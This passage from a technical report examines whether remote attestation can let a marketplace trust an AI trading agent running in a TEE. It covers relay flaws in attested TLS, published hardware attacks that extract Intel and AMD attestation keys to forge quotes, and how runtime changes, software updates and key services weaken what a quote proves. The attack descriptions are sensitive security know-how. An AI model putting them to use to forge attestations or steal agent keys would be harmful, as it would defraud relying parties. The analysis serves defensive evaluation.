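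Still, it is reasonable to expect a protocol to retain some security after a key leaks. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems pointed out that the key exchange in TLS already limits the damage. Someone who steals a server's signing key can impersonate the server from then on, but can't use the key to decrypt sessions recorded earlier.

Attestation after the handshake also has open problems. Jonathan Hoyland of Cloudflare told the meeting that exported authenticators don't bind to each other, so a client that asks for evidence twice in one connection has no guarantee that both answers come from the same device. Sardar thought measurements taken while the machine runs should provide this guarantee, but his model treated them as constants. At an earlier meeting, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation succeeds, according to minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*.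 *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) reported no known attacks on the approach in April, but the formal analysis was still under way a month earlier.

The working group has not endorsed either approach in its published minutes. In March, the chairs wanted to adopt a document on use cases first and then compare solutions against it. Only seven of the 26 people who answered had read the latest draft for attestation during the handshake. Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues nevertheless asked for the draft's adoption, and argued in their slides for the IETF meeting that including the message record in the evidence prevents the reuse of old attestations. Sardar and colleagues answer that relay is still possible because that record contains no shared secret. In August, Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues posted a new version, still as an individual submission, according to the document history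 of *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026).

The researchers broke one way of connecting evidence to a session. Their result does not extend to the hardware, which they assumed to be sound in their models. Van Lare (2026) makes the same point about scope in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, arguing that the hardware still isolates programs and signs genuine evidence. Press reports went further than the research, and SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presented the finding as a possible flaw in confidential computing itself.

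Van Lare, an executive at the security company Anjuna, recommends the method his company sells. The operator of a service attests each TEE and then releases a shared secret to it, and the two ends use the secret to set up their connection. He argues that an impostor with identical software would never receive the secret because it could not pass attestation. But an identical program in a genuine TEE would pass, unless the release policy also names the permitted machines. The secret also has to reach the right TEE, so delivery needs a binding between evidence and recipient much like the one that failed in TLS.

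*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a different approach, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's gʸ in the evidence. The client checks this hash against the gʸ it received. An attacker with a stolen signing key could no longer substitute his own gʸ, and if he passed on the genuine one, he couldn't compute the session's keys. The client has to trust the virtual machine's kernel and TLS software to generate y inside the virtual machine and keep it there. This choice of report data isn't among the seven that Sardar's team tested.

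### An agent that signs every message

The marketplace may not need to rely on the connection for everything if the trading agent generates its key pair inside the TEE, the marketplace checks a quote for the public key K once, and the agent then signs every order.

Relaying a quote gains an attacker little under this arrangement. He can copy the quote and the public key K, but he can't sign an order without the matching private key. A signed order is valid over any connection, so someone in the middle can delay or discard it but can't alter it.

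The signature protects only what the agent sends. If the marketplace sends a customer's balance over a relayed connection, the attacker can read it. He can also change what the agent reads, so if the agent signs only the word "accept", he can show it one offer and attach its signature to another. The agent should sign a hash of the offer together with the marketplace's name and a number it never reuses. To keep its messages secret, the marketplace could encrypt them to a second key that the agent generated in the TEE and included in the same quote.

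Diversion mostly fails once the marketplace has recorded K, because another copy of the program will have generated a different key. The first contact is still vulnerable, because a marketplace that accepts any key with a matching measurement might record the key of a rival's copy. The marketplace therefore needs other evidence of whose agent it is, such as a certificate or a registry entry. Recording a released or derived key doesn't protect against diversion even after the first contact, because several copies may share that key.

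A stolen key does more damage here than in TLS, because the marketplace might trust K for months, while a temporary TLS key may last for one connection. A thief who has the private half of K can sign orders without contacting the agent again, whereas the relay attack above needs a fresh quote from the genuine agent for each connection. Attesting later in the handshake does not reduce the damage from a stolen key.

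The agent can limit the loss by replacing K often and attesting each new key. For a large payment, the marketplace could also ask for a new quote over the hash of that order. The thief couldn't get one from the genuine agent, provided the agent's program requests such quotes only for orders it has made itself.

The marketplace would be vulnerable to the same mistakes in checking software. If its software accepted empty report data, as Cocos AI's could, anyone with a genuine quote for the right program could register their own key. An attacker who had extracted a platform's attestation key could do the same without that mistake.

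## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that signs the attestations

Researchers have extracted attestation signing keys from server processors several times. Between September 2025 and May 2026, they published four notable attacks on the hardware that signs attestation quotes. At least three of these let an attacker forge quotes with valid signatures.

### One secret beneath both claims

The marketplace can rely on a quote only if the protected hardware alone can use the attestation key. An attacker who has this key, or the platform key that certifies it, can forge a quote. He can put the published agent's measurement in the body, and fill the report data with the marketplace's nonce and the hash of a key from his laptop. The signature verifies, and the certificates lead to the chip maker's root. He can include the correct nonce because he signs after receiving it, and he can prove possession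 of the key he is registering because he holds it.

The claims about the agent's code and the key's origin therefore both fail, since they assume that the hardware signed the quote. The published agent may not be running anywhere. An HSM's record of where a key was generated would remain valid, because the HSM's vendor vouches for it separately, but the claim about the code would still fail.

An attacker who can read a TEE's memory may instead steal the agent's key. The quote is still genuine and the published program is still running, but the attacker can also sign as the agent.

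### Three attacks on the memory bus

Three of the attacks use an interposer, a circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to memory, so only ciphertext passes through the board. But current server chips use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key is unchanged. An attacker watching the traffic can recognize a value seen before without decrypting it, and this can be enough to work out a secret key.

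In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from the SGX in older personal computers. That version varied the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted to support 1 TB.

Attacks on the memory bus date back to at least 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues used one to learn which addresses an enclave was reading (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000; the newer attacks cost far less.

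| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 30, 2025 | October 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
| Hardware attacked | Intel SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX on 5th Gen Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, DDR5 memory |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Reads traffic | Redirects traffic, which allows an attacker to corrupt or replay memory | Reads traffic |
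| What the researchers obtained | SGX attestation key | Secrets from protected memory | Intel platform key; on AMD, signing keys of a program in the virtual machine |

TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap all require physical access to the server. In TEE.fail, the attacker also has to modify the host's operating system, which the operator already controls. The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and from The Hacker News (2025). WireTap's team told The Hacker News that an attacker with the extracted key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

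TEE.fail probably matters most for agents, since many of the systems that host them use TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted the platform key from a machine that Intel's verification rated "UpToDate", its best result. They then used it to certify their own attestation keys and signed arbitrary quotes outside any TEE. The marketplace's check of the patch level would not have helped, because the machine was fully patched. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the affected DDR5 platforms as 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6.

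Chuang and colleagues report recovering signing keys used by ordinary cryptographic software in the virtual machine on AMD's chips. An attacker could steal the key of an agent running there, and the agent's quotes would still be genuine.

### What the researchers did with the keys

An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reviews the consequences in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The extraction took under 45 minutes in WireTap and about 15 in TEE.fail. WireTap's team demonstrated its attack against four blockchain networks. The team joined the test network of one of them, Secret Network, with a forged attestation and received the secret seed that the network gives to trusted nodes.

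Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret Network's master key by reading a node's own private key out of its enclave, without using the platform key or attacking the quoting enclave. All the network's validators share the master key, so one compromised machine exposes everyone's data. An agent that runs in several copies that share one released or derived key would have the same weakness.

BuilderNet operators assemble Ethereum blocks inside TDX machines, which are supposed to keep users' pending transactions private. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The Ritual engineer adds that the attack targeted a non-production instance and that BuilderNet admits only approved operators.

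Chuang and colleagues also broke the guarantees of applications built on Dstack, the framework that ran TEE_HEE. They presented an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU workloads without any protection. The attack didn't require Nvidia's signing key. Omega's defense against such a swap would fail too, because someone who can forge the processor's quote can put the hash of any GPU report in it. The machine's operator could then read every prompt a user sends to a supposedly private model.

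A forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed Automata's on-chain verification on a test network. Automata supplies smart contracts that check quotes for other projects, and its design document lists autonomous AI agents as one of two main uses. A marketplace that compared measurements would have rejected this quote, but the forgers could just as easily have written the expected ones. According to the Ritual engineer, the researchers name ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among the projects that lose their guarantees if they rely on Automata's check.

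The researchers' demonstrations don't show how often anyone has used such an attack for profit. Inspecting attestation quotes wouldn't show it either, because a forged quote looks the same as a genuine one.

### Forging AMD's reports by software alone

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the secret behind AMD's attestation keys without touching the hardware. Every SEV-SNP chip derives its signing key by repeatedly hashing a root seed stored in the chip, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. Because the hash can't be reversed, an attacker who breaks old firmware should be unable to compute the key for a newer version.

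Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from an EPYC 7413, which belongs to Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. With the seed, they can compute the key for every firmware version and forge a report that claims the latest one. A marketplace therefore can't block these forgeries by requiring up-to-date firmware.

The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite its stored firmware, which server management tools can provide remotely. AMD's threat model includes a malicious host, so this attack is harder to dismiss than one that requires an interposer. Physical security doesn't stop an administrator who can carry out the attack without opening the machine.

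AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, since the attack depends on an earlier flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but AMD introduced versioned keys so that a break of old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Unless AMD finds a remedy, a marketplace is probably safest refusing quotes from that generation.

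Other software attacks are easier to contain. StackWarp, a 2026 attack, can corrupt data or redirect a program inside a running SEV-SNP machine. Shen and Qin write that AMD has responded with an update that raises the reported version number, so a checker can refuse machines without the update.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both responded on the day TEE.fail became public. Intel wrote that the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope, and it doesn't plan a CVE entry. It points to a 2021 publication about SGX on servers and says the memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical capabilities. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

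Chuang and colleagues don't deny that the makers had said so, but they object that people use the hardware for something else. The makers design server TEEs for data centers, where the operator provides physical security, while many applications adopt TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting an operator. Blockchain networks often admit any machine that presents a valid quote, wherever it is located.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if physical attacks are out of scope, because the customer still relies on the company running the chip to keep people with interposers away.

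The chip makers have a good case that they broke no promise, but it is weaker when the relying party is a stranger who has only a quote to rely on. Intel says that relying parties should understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but a standard quote contains no information about that protection. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where it is running.

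### An agent on the operator's machine, and one in the cloud

An operator who owns the machine has the physical access these attacks require. With some skill and less than $1,000 of equipment, he can forge a quote for a key on his laptop, or leave the agent running and read its key. To forge a quote, he doesn't have to attack the machine the agent runs on, since a key from any genuine machine of an accepted type will do. This may be too much trouble if the agent controls only a few dollars, but if it controls far more than the equipment costs, the quote is weak evidence that the operator hasn't forged it or read the agent's key, and the marketplace must again rely mostly on his word. The same would be true of TEE_HEE today, since its operator apparently had the machine within reach.

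An operator who rents a machine from a large cloud provider can't attach anything to its memory. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers, and considers an interposer attack there hard to carry out without witnesses. The provider could still carry out the attack itself, and a government could compel it to cooperate in secret. Hosting in a large cloud is still a great improvement for a marketplace that mainly fears a dishonest developer.

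But the marketplace also has to know that the quote came from the data center. According to the Ritual engineer, a TDX quote from Google's cloud has no signature from Google that ties the machine to Google's premises. Google publishes its firmware, so anyone can run it on a TDX machine at home and get a matching quote. An operator could therefore claim to rent from Google while sending forged quotes from his own machine. The engineer mentions reports that Google was working on a remedy.

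Two other providers already give such evidence, each with a drawback. Microsoft's Azure adds its own certificate chain, but the hardware's initial measurement covers Microsoft's management layer rather than the customer's operating system, which a virtual TPM measures instead. With AWS Nitro, the evidence is Amazon's signature on the attestation document, and no one but Amazon vouches for the attestation.

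### Evidence of where a machine stands

Several proposals would add this missing evidence to ordinary attestation. Most use an identifier that is unique to each machine and appears in its quote or the accompanying certificates. The owner of a data center signs a statement listing the identifier of a machine on its premises, and a checker confirms that it matches the identifier in the quote or certificates.

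Checking the machine's identifier against the owner's list works even against someone with a stolen key. The chip maker's certificate ties each platform key to its own machine's identifier, so a stolen key can only sign as the machine it came from. The forgery fails unless that machine is on the list.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered |
|---|---|---|
| VLEK, an alternative signing key from AMD | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
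| Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), from Intel | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a TPM security chip | Intel TDX, and systems with similar features |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations that inspect machines and vote | Machines the members have registered |

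Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking time on Intel hardware and tested the Arm version only in emulation. By contrast, he writes, a TPM quote in DCEA, the design proposed in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM has its own weaknesses. But DCEA can give evidence about the host's software, which POE does not cover. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who both helped design DCEA, think POE may be enough where one company owns and runs everything, and that DCEA is more relevant where the parties don't trust each other.

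Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor mitigates the diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. His argument assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks and that any copy of an approved program is as good as another. The second assumption would not hold for the marketplace, because a rival trader's agent in the same data center would pass the check.

All of these proposals again require trust in the data center's owner or the people who inspect the site. They also depend on up-to-date inventories. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data center operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and that it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider corrected its list. An attacker might also have extracted a machine's key before the machine arrived. With POE, the owner can reset the machine on installation, which gives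 it a new identifier and makes endorsements of the old one useless.

Few of these schemes are in wide use. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney were still revising the draft format in July (*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, 2026). According to Benny_Intel's post on the company's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel has released a first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers. When the Ritual engineer wrote, the Proof of Cloud Alliance relied on human witnesses and had no registry that outsiders could query.

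### Other repairs

The quickest repair is to **admit only approved machines**. WireTap recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes, and the Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond the quote or added them. Whoever keeps the list of approved machines becomes a trusted party. Secret Network lets machines on Azure join without individual approval, but others must be on a list or approved by a vote. An open registry of agents would need something similar, because anyone can register with a forged quote.

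**Using hardware from several makers** protects against a flaw in one maker's chips, such as the one in AMD's Milan chips. A marketplace could require an agent to run on both an Intel and an AMD machine, and accept an order only if both agree on it. The Ritual engineer notes that running the same work under several operators makes tampering easier to detect but secrets harder to keep, since each machine that holds a secret is another place to steal it. Splitting the agent key so that both machines must take part in each signature would avoid this, but signing would take longer and use more network traffic. Two untampered copies of a language model can also choose different actions, which makes it harder to require agreement. An operator who owns both machines can attack both, since TEE.fail recovered keys from Intel and AMD hardware.

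Revocation helps only after someone discovers a theft, and a careful thief gives no sign of it. The chip maker then has to receive a report and update its lists. Sakurai expects an organization that endorses its own machines to act faster by withdrawing the endorsement. Either way, the marketplace depends on someone else to notice and respond. Revocation also leaves the weakness in place, so an operator who gets new keys for the machine can extract them again.

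Memory integrity protection does not require trusting any additional party. Intel offers a mode on 5th Gen Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that detects altered memory, and says it gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode would presumably not stop WireTap and TEE.fail, which read memory without altering it.

To stop attackers from reading data, the processor would have to encrypt the same data differently each time. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can make existing chips do this, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. The Ritual engineer describes research into open chip designs that would resist physical attack without requiring trust in Intel, AMD or a cloud provider. One part of this research is a four-year program on a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in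 the silicon.

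## Whether the attested program stays the same after launch

A quote goes out of date even if nobody attacks the hardware. The marketplace might check its trading agent's quote in January and still accept orders signed with the same key in June. The quote covers what the machine loaded at launch and what its software had added to the runtime registers by the time the quote was signed, but nothing that happened afterward.

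A fresh nonce doesn't make an old launch measurement any newer, so the IETF's *RFC 9334* warns relying parties to limit how long they rely on an attestation result.

An old measurement can still be accurate. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026) gives the example of a bootloader, whose measurement normally changes only when someone updates the bootloader. The marketplace has a different problem, because an agent can change a great deal while its measurement stays the same.

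### Changes that leave the measurement alone

Many agents install software packages or write scripts and run them. The launch measurement may cover the interpreter that runs a script, but it can't cover a script that didn't exist at launch. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) suggests fixing an agent's set of tools before each session and including it in the measurement. This could work for an agent with ten narrow tools, but an agent with a command shell can still run almost anything.

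Prompts can also change after launch. Nguyen and Husain's simulation compares the prompt's hash only once, when a request first enters the federation, so that check would miss an edit made a minute later.

An operator can also stop the machine and restart it from a copy of last week's disk. The agent would then have last week's memory, and might repeat a payment or act on a permission that a client has since withdrawn. *Dstack* suggests that developers store a counter with the agent's data and raise it at every important update. After a restart, the program refuses any data whose counter is lower than the last known value. That value has to be kept somewhere the operator can't reset it, such as the blockchain that counted posts for Bobu's Magic Show.

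Memory corruption changes a program while it runs. The TEE stops the host from writing directly to the agent's memory. But the agent has to accept input, and a bug in the code that handles input can let an attacker corrupt that memory.

### Control-flow attestation

Suppose the trading agent checks a spending limit and then calls a function that signs the order. An attacker sends an offer too long for the space reserved for it, and the excess overwrites the address of the instruction the program should run next. The program jumps to the signing function and skips the check. It has run only instructions from the published code, so a hash of that code taken after the attack would still match the original. According to *TRACES* (2024), a paper on auditing embedded devices, attackers can chain such jumps to produce arbitrary behavior without modifying the code.

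In **control-flow attestation**, extra instructions in the program, or special hardware, log every jump, call and return in protected memory. The verifier receives the log and compares it with the paths that the program's code allows. In this example, it would find a jump to the signing function that the code doesn't permit at that point.

Early systems sent the verifier a single hash of the program's whole execution path. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) explains that nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long path from such a hash, so most recent systems send a full log of the path. A hijacked device could refuse to send anything, so some newer designs pause the program until the verifier confirms that it trusts the log. A trading agent probably couldn't tolerate many such pauses.

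Much of this work concerns small embedded devices. *HPCCFA* (2026) adapts the method to TEEs by using the processor's performance counters to trace the program. A second enclave checks the trace while the program runs, so it can prevent a leak instead of reporting one afterwards. The paper also warns that systems that learn the allowed paths by watching normal runs may reject a legitimate path they haven't seen.

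The log doesn't help if the attacker overwrites the $100 spending limit with $1 million. The order then passes the program's check, and the program signs it, following a permitted path throughout. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes data-flow attestation, which is meant to cover such cases by adding data inputs to the evidence.

### External-input attestation

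Both attacks on the spending limit begin with an unexpected write into the program's memory. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, therefore record what enters the program and not the path it takes. They keep a running hash M and update it with each input e:

Mᵢ = Hash(Mᵢ₋₁, Hash(eᵢ))

An added, missing or altered input changes the final value, and so does a change in the order.

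Their prototype for AMD's SEV-SNP uses a small monitor at the virtual machine's highest privilege level:

1. The host puts an input in memory that it shares with the monitor.
2. The monitor copies the input to a buffer that the host can't reach, hashes the copy and updates M. Because it hashes its own copy, the host can't swap the input afterwards.
3. The monitor sets a flag to show that the input is fresh.
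4. The program checks the flag, reads the input, and clears both. If the flag isn't set, the program stops.
5. The user receives M with the answer, computes the expected value from the inputs they sent, and compares the two.

The launch measurement covers the monitor, and the program can't write to the monitor's memory. An input that hijacks the program is therefore already in the record, and the hijacked program can't remove it. Replies from the operating system also count as inputs. If the program receives an unexpected or unsupported system call, it halts.

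Huang and colleagues argue that if the launch measurement and M both match, the program is in a trusted state. They treat a crash caused by the user's own input as a reliability problem rather than a security problem. This is a large exception for the marketplace, because if it forwards a rival trader's oversized offer to the agent, that offer counts as one of its own inputs, and M will match even if the offer hijacks the agent. Comparing M exposes inputs that the host added or changed, but only if the verifier knows every legitimate input.

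For the security tests, Huang and colleagues wrote two small vulnerable programs, one with a buffer overflow and one that used memory the host had already released. They report that EXIA mitigates both attacks but give no detection rate. They mostly credit the new input interface, which keeps the program from using the host's raw data or sharing a pointer with the host. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well comparing hashes would expose an attack on a large program.

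The performance tests are more extensive.

| Workload | Platform | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Training two small image classifiers | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.44% to 5.89% |
| Running the same classifiers | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.53% to 18.30% |
| Training a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters | Penglai | 0.47% |
| Database commands | Penglai | 0.29% to 1.38% |
| Managing keys, signing and verifying | Penglai | 0.06% to 2.14% |

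For the classifiers, the overhead fell as the program processed more images at a time. Penglai is a research TEE that the team ran in an emulator, so its percentages may differ on a real chip. On AMD's hardware, nearly all the overhead comes from hashing, which takes 1.51 milliseconds for each 4 KB of input. At that rate, hashing a megabyte of web pages would take about 0.4 seconds, which is probably acceptable for an agent that already waits several seconds for a language model.

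### An agent that writes and runs its own code

As currently designed, neither method could follow such an agent. Control-flow attestation requires the permitted paths to be specified in advance, so they don't include those of a script the agent writes later. If an interpreter runs the script, the log of the interpreter's own jumps can look normal whatever the script does, because interpreters are designed to run arbitrary scripts.

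External-input attestation fails because the marketplace doesn't know in advance what the trading agent will read from news pages, other markets' prices and its model's answers. The agent could hand over a full list of its inputs, and M would show that nothing was left out. But the marketplace would then have to judge whether each input was harmless, and it would see other clients' messages. The script comes from inside the program, so it would enter the record only if the agent read it back from a file. Huang and colleagues' list of supported system calls doesn't include one for starting another program, so their prototype would presumably halt an agent that tried to run a script that way.

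A monitor can instead record an agent's actions, whatever code produces them. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose this for agents on supercomputers. Software on each machine intercepts an agent's system calls and sends signed reports to a central verifier, which compares them with limits on files, network addresses and tools. The system detected all four kinds of attack the team implemented. Checking the limits alone gave a detection rate of 75%, and matching known attack patterns accounted for the rest.

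However, Li and colleagues assume that the defender controls the computers and that the attacker starts without administrator rights. Their monitor's reports can protect an organization from its own hijacked agent, but an operator could falsify them. For the marketplace to trust these reports, the monitor would have to run inside the TEE, where the agent couldn't alter it, and the quote would have to cover the monitor's code.

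### Runtime registers and repeated quotes

Software can keep adding events to TDX's four runtime registers after launch. Each addition replaces a register's value R with Hash(R ‖ hash of the event). On Phala's machines, the last register covers the application's configuration, its tie to the key service, and an instance identifier.

A developer could keep using such a register after startup. Each time the trading agent wrote a script, its managing program would hash the script and extend the register before running it. A new quote would commit to every script recorded so far, in order. The marketplace would still have to read the scripts or accept only those from an approved set, but it could tell which scripts had been recorded.

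A fresh quote shows the marketplace the machine's current patch level and any events recorded since January. If it covers the public key again, it also confirms that a machine with this measurement can still put that key in its report data. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses a new attestation for every response, with a hash of the user's message and the answer. This ties each answer to the measured program, but the measurement still dates from launch.

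Quotes cover only recorded events. An intruder who takes over the program that extends the register can run scripts without recording them, and the next quote will have the same measurements as the last one.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies a related problem in microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances. These devices hash their whole program memory at every attestation, which reveals a changed program only if it is still in memory. An attacker can change the software in an electricity sensor, report false readings, and restore the original before the daily check. Checking at random times doesn't solve this, because the malicious program can erase itself when it detects an attestation request.

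RATA adds a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed. The device's evidence covers this record, so the verifier learns how long the current program has been in place. One version requires a secure clock, while the other instead requires the device to authenticate the verifier's requests.

An attacker has an easier task on a TDX or SEV-SNP machine than on a sensor, because the hardware never repeats the launch measurement. After weeks under an intruder's control, the machine can still give the same launch measurement as on its first day, so the intruder doesn't need to restore anything. RATA would be hard to transfer to such machines because it was designed for chips with about 64 KB of memory that run code only from a separate program area. An agent's virtual machine loads new code all the time, so a record of the last change would nearly always show a recent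 one.

Two matching quotes also don't prove that the machine ran continuously between them. The operator may have restarted it, perhaps from an old disk. If the program generates a new key at every start and never saves it, the same public key in both quotes shows there was no restart. A key that the program can recover after a restart doesn't show this.

### An update that keeps the key

Software updates are the most ordinary way for an agent to change, and an outside key service can keep the agent's key the same throughout. In Dstack, the service derives each application's key k from its own root key. *PASS* (2026), a paper on blockchain wallets, gives the formula

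k = HMAC(root key, application identifier)

where HMAC is a keyed hash. The formula gives the same k for as long as the root key and the identifier stay the same. The Dstack paper describes the identifier as a hash of the application's code and configuration, which would change with every update. In the system now in use, however, Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes one contract per application, which can approve several hashes under the same identity.

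Suppose the trading agent uses this system. Version 1 has hash h₁, version 2 has hash h₂, and K is the public key for k.

1. In January, the contract lists h₁. Version 1 starts and sends the key service a quote containing h₁. The service verifies the quote, confirms that the contract allows both this hash and this machine, and releases k.
2. The marketplace checks a quote that contains h₁, its nonce and the hash of K. Everything matches, so it records K as the agent's key.
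3. In June, the contract's owner adds h₂.
4. Version 2 starts. The key service makes the same checks, finds h₂ on the list, and releases the same k.
5. Version 2 signs an order, and the marketplace verifies it with K.

The January quote is still valid in June. Intel's signature still verifies, h₁ is still the hash of version 1, and the report data still contains the hash of K. The quote is accurate evidence about January, but the marketplace has been using it to conclude that version 1 signs the orders, which is no longer true.

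Asking for a new quote doesn't fully solve this. Adding h₂ doesn't remove h₁, so the operator can run both versions at once, with version 1 answering requests for quotes and version 2 signing orders. Each quote will contain h₁ and K. A version number inside the order wouldn't help either, because a dishonest version 2 could write "1". A quote that covers the order would identify the version, but each order would need its own quote. Without such quotes, the marketplace should treat K as the key of every version that has ever been able to obtain it.

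### Who can approve the new version

The owner of the application's contract, initially the wallet that deployed it, decides which hashes to add. Phala describes how a developer with such a wallet can approve and install an update with a single command. Attestation with this key service would then offer an outsider little protection from that developer beyond a public record of the change.

The owner can instead be a multisig, a contract that acts only when enough of its members sign. Lit Protocol, a key-management project for blockchain applications, requires two of four signers to approve each release, according to its *Upgrade governance*. Before signing, the signers are supposed to confirm that the build came from a reviewed version of the source, recompute its hash, and review what has changed since the last release. An approved hash takes effect as soon as the multisig carries out the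 transaction.

Phala recommends stricter settings for production: five to seven signers from at least two organizations, approval by two thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect. Lit's arrangement has a lower threshold and no delay. The delay matters most to outsiders because it gives the marketplace time to examine version 2, or to stop accepting K, before version 2 can sign anything.

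A separate two-of-three Phala multisig approves the operating-system images and the key service's own machines. A malicious operating system could read the agent's key, so the marketplace has to trust this multisig's signers as well as Lit's.

The upgrade rule can also be part of the measured program. In *It Takes Two to #MeToo*, a 2018 paper on autonomous programs in enclaves, each enclave shares its key only with enclaves that run identical code. The paper acknowledges that an upgrade path undermines this rule, and proposes an exception that requires extra approvals, for example from senior managers. The first version's code contains these conditions, so anyone who reads that code knows who can replace it.

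*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) describes a different design, in which a measured framework accepts new application code from the developer and runs it. The measurement covers only the framework, so it stays the same when the application changes. A checker who sees the same hash in January and June would have to read the framework's source to discover that the hash doesn't cover the application.

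### What a third party has to check

To rely on K under Phala's arrangement, the marketplace has to look at more than a quote:

- **The history of approvals.** The contract can confirm that a particular hash is on the list, as in the checks that Lit Protocol publishes. To find hashes it doesn't know about, the marketplace has to go through the contract's past transactions, and it has to review the code behind each one.
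- **The owner and its rules.** It should find out who owns the contract, how many signatures a change requires, and whether there is a delay. The owner can also transfer the contract to someone else, so the marketplace has to keep watching.
- **The key service.** It needs to know who approves the service's machines and how they hold the root key. In Dstack's simpler design, each machine has a complete copy, so breaking into one is enough. In the other design, an attacker has to compromise several.
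- **What each hash covers.** In Phala's system, the hash includes the names of the environment variables that a program may read. If it doesn't cover their values and the agent reads its model's address from one, the operator could switch models without any approval. The configuration also has to identify each container image by its digest, because a label such as "latest" can point to a new image tomorrow.

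Removing a hash from the list doesn't protect a key the program already held. If a malicious version 2 held k for an hour, it could have sent k to its operator, who could still sign orders long after the owner removes h₂. The marketplace therefore needs the list's full history, not just its current contents. Only a new key solves the problem, and to get one in Dstack, the service would have to replace the root key itself, because replacing only the shares of it that different machines hold leaves every application's key unchanged.

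Lit keeps the hashes of earlier versions on the list so that it can return to a previous release without a vote. If version 1 had a flaw that leaked its key, whoever deploys the software could restart version 1 and exploit the flaw, unless the signers had removed h₁ from the list.

### Keys that end with the instance

The trading agent could instead generate its key at each start, keep it only in memory, and never export it. After the update, version 2 would have a different key, K₂, and its orders would fail verification under K. The marketplace would notice at once, request a quote for K₂, and find h₂ in it, without having to follow a contract or trust its signers.

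The table compares this with a released key and with a key derived from the program's measurement, as in the design by Bruno and colleagues. It assumes that the program never exports its key.

| | Generated at each start | Derived from the measurement | Released to approved versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a restart | New key | Same key | Same key |
| After an update | New key | New key | Same key |
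| Who can give new code the same key | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever controls the approvals |

A key that is lost when the instance ends is inconvenient for anything that has to last. If K controls a wallet, a power failure makes the money in it unreachable. Version 1 could transfer the money to K₂ before shutting down, but its code would need a rule for which successor to trust, and an auditor would have to examine that rule. The Dstack paper gives a similar reason for using a key service: data encrypted with a key tied to one chip can't move to another machine.

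An agent could use a released key to control its wallet and decrypt its stored data, and a key generated at each start to sign its orders. The marketplace would have to attest the signing key again after every restart or update, so a new version couldn't sign orders under the old attestation. The people who approve new versions would still control access to the wallet. Even a key generated at startup stays the same if the agent later downloads and runs new code.

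## Whether an intact agent behaves well

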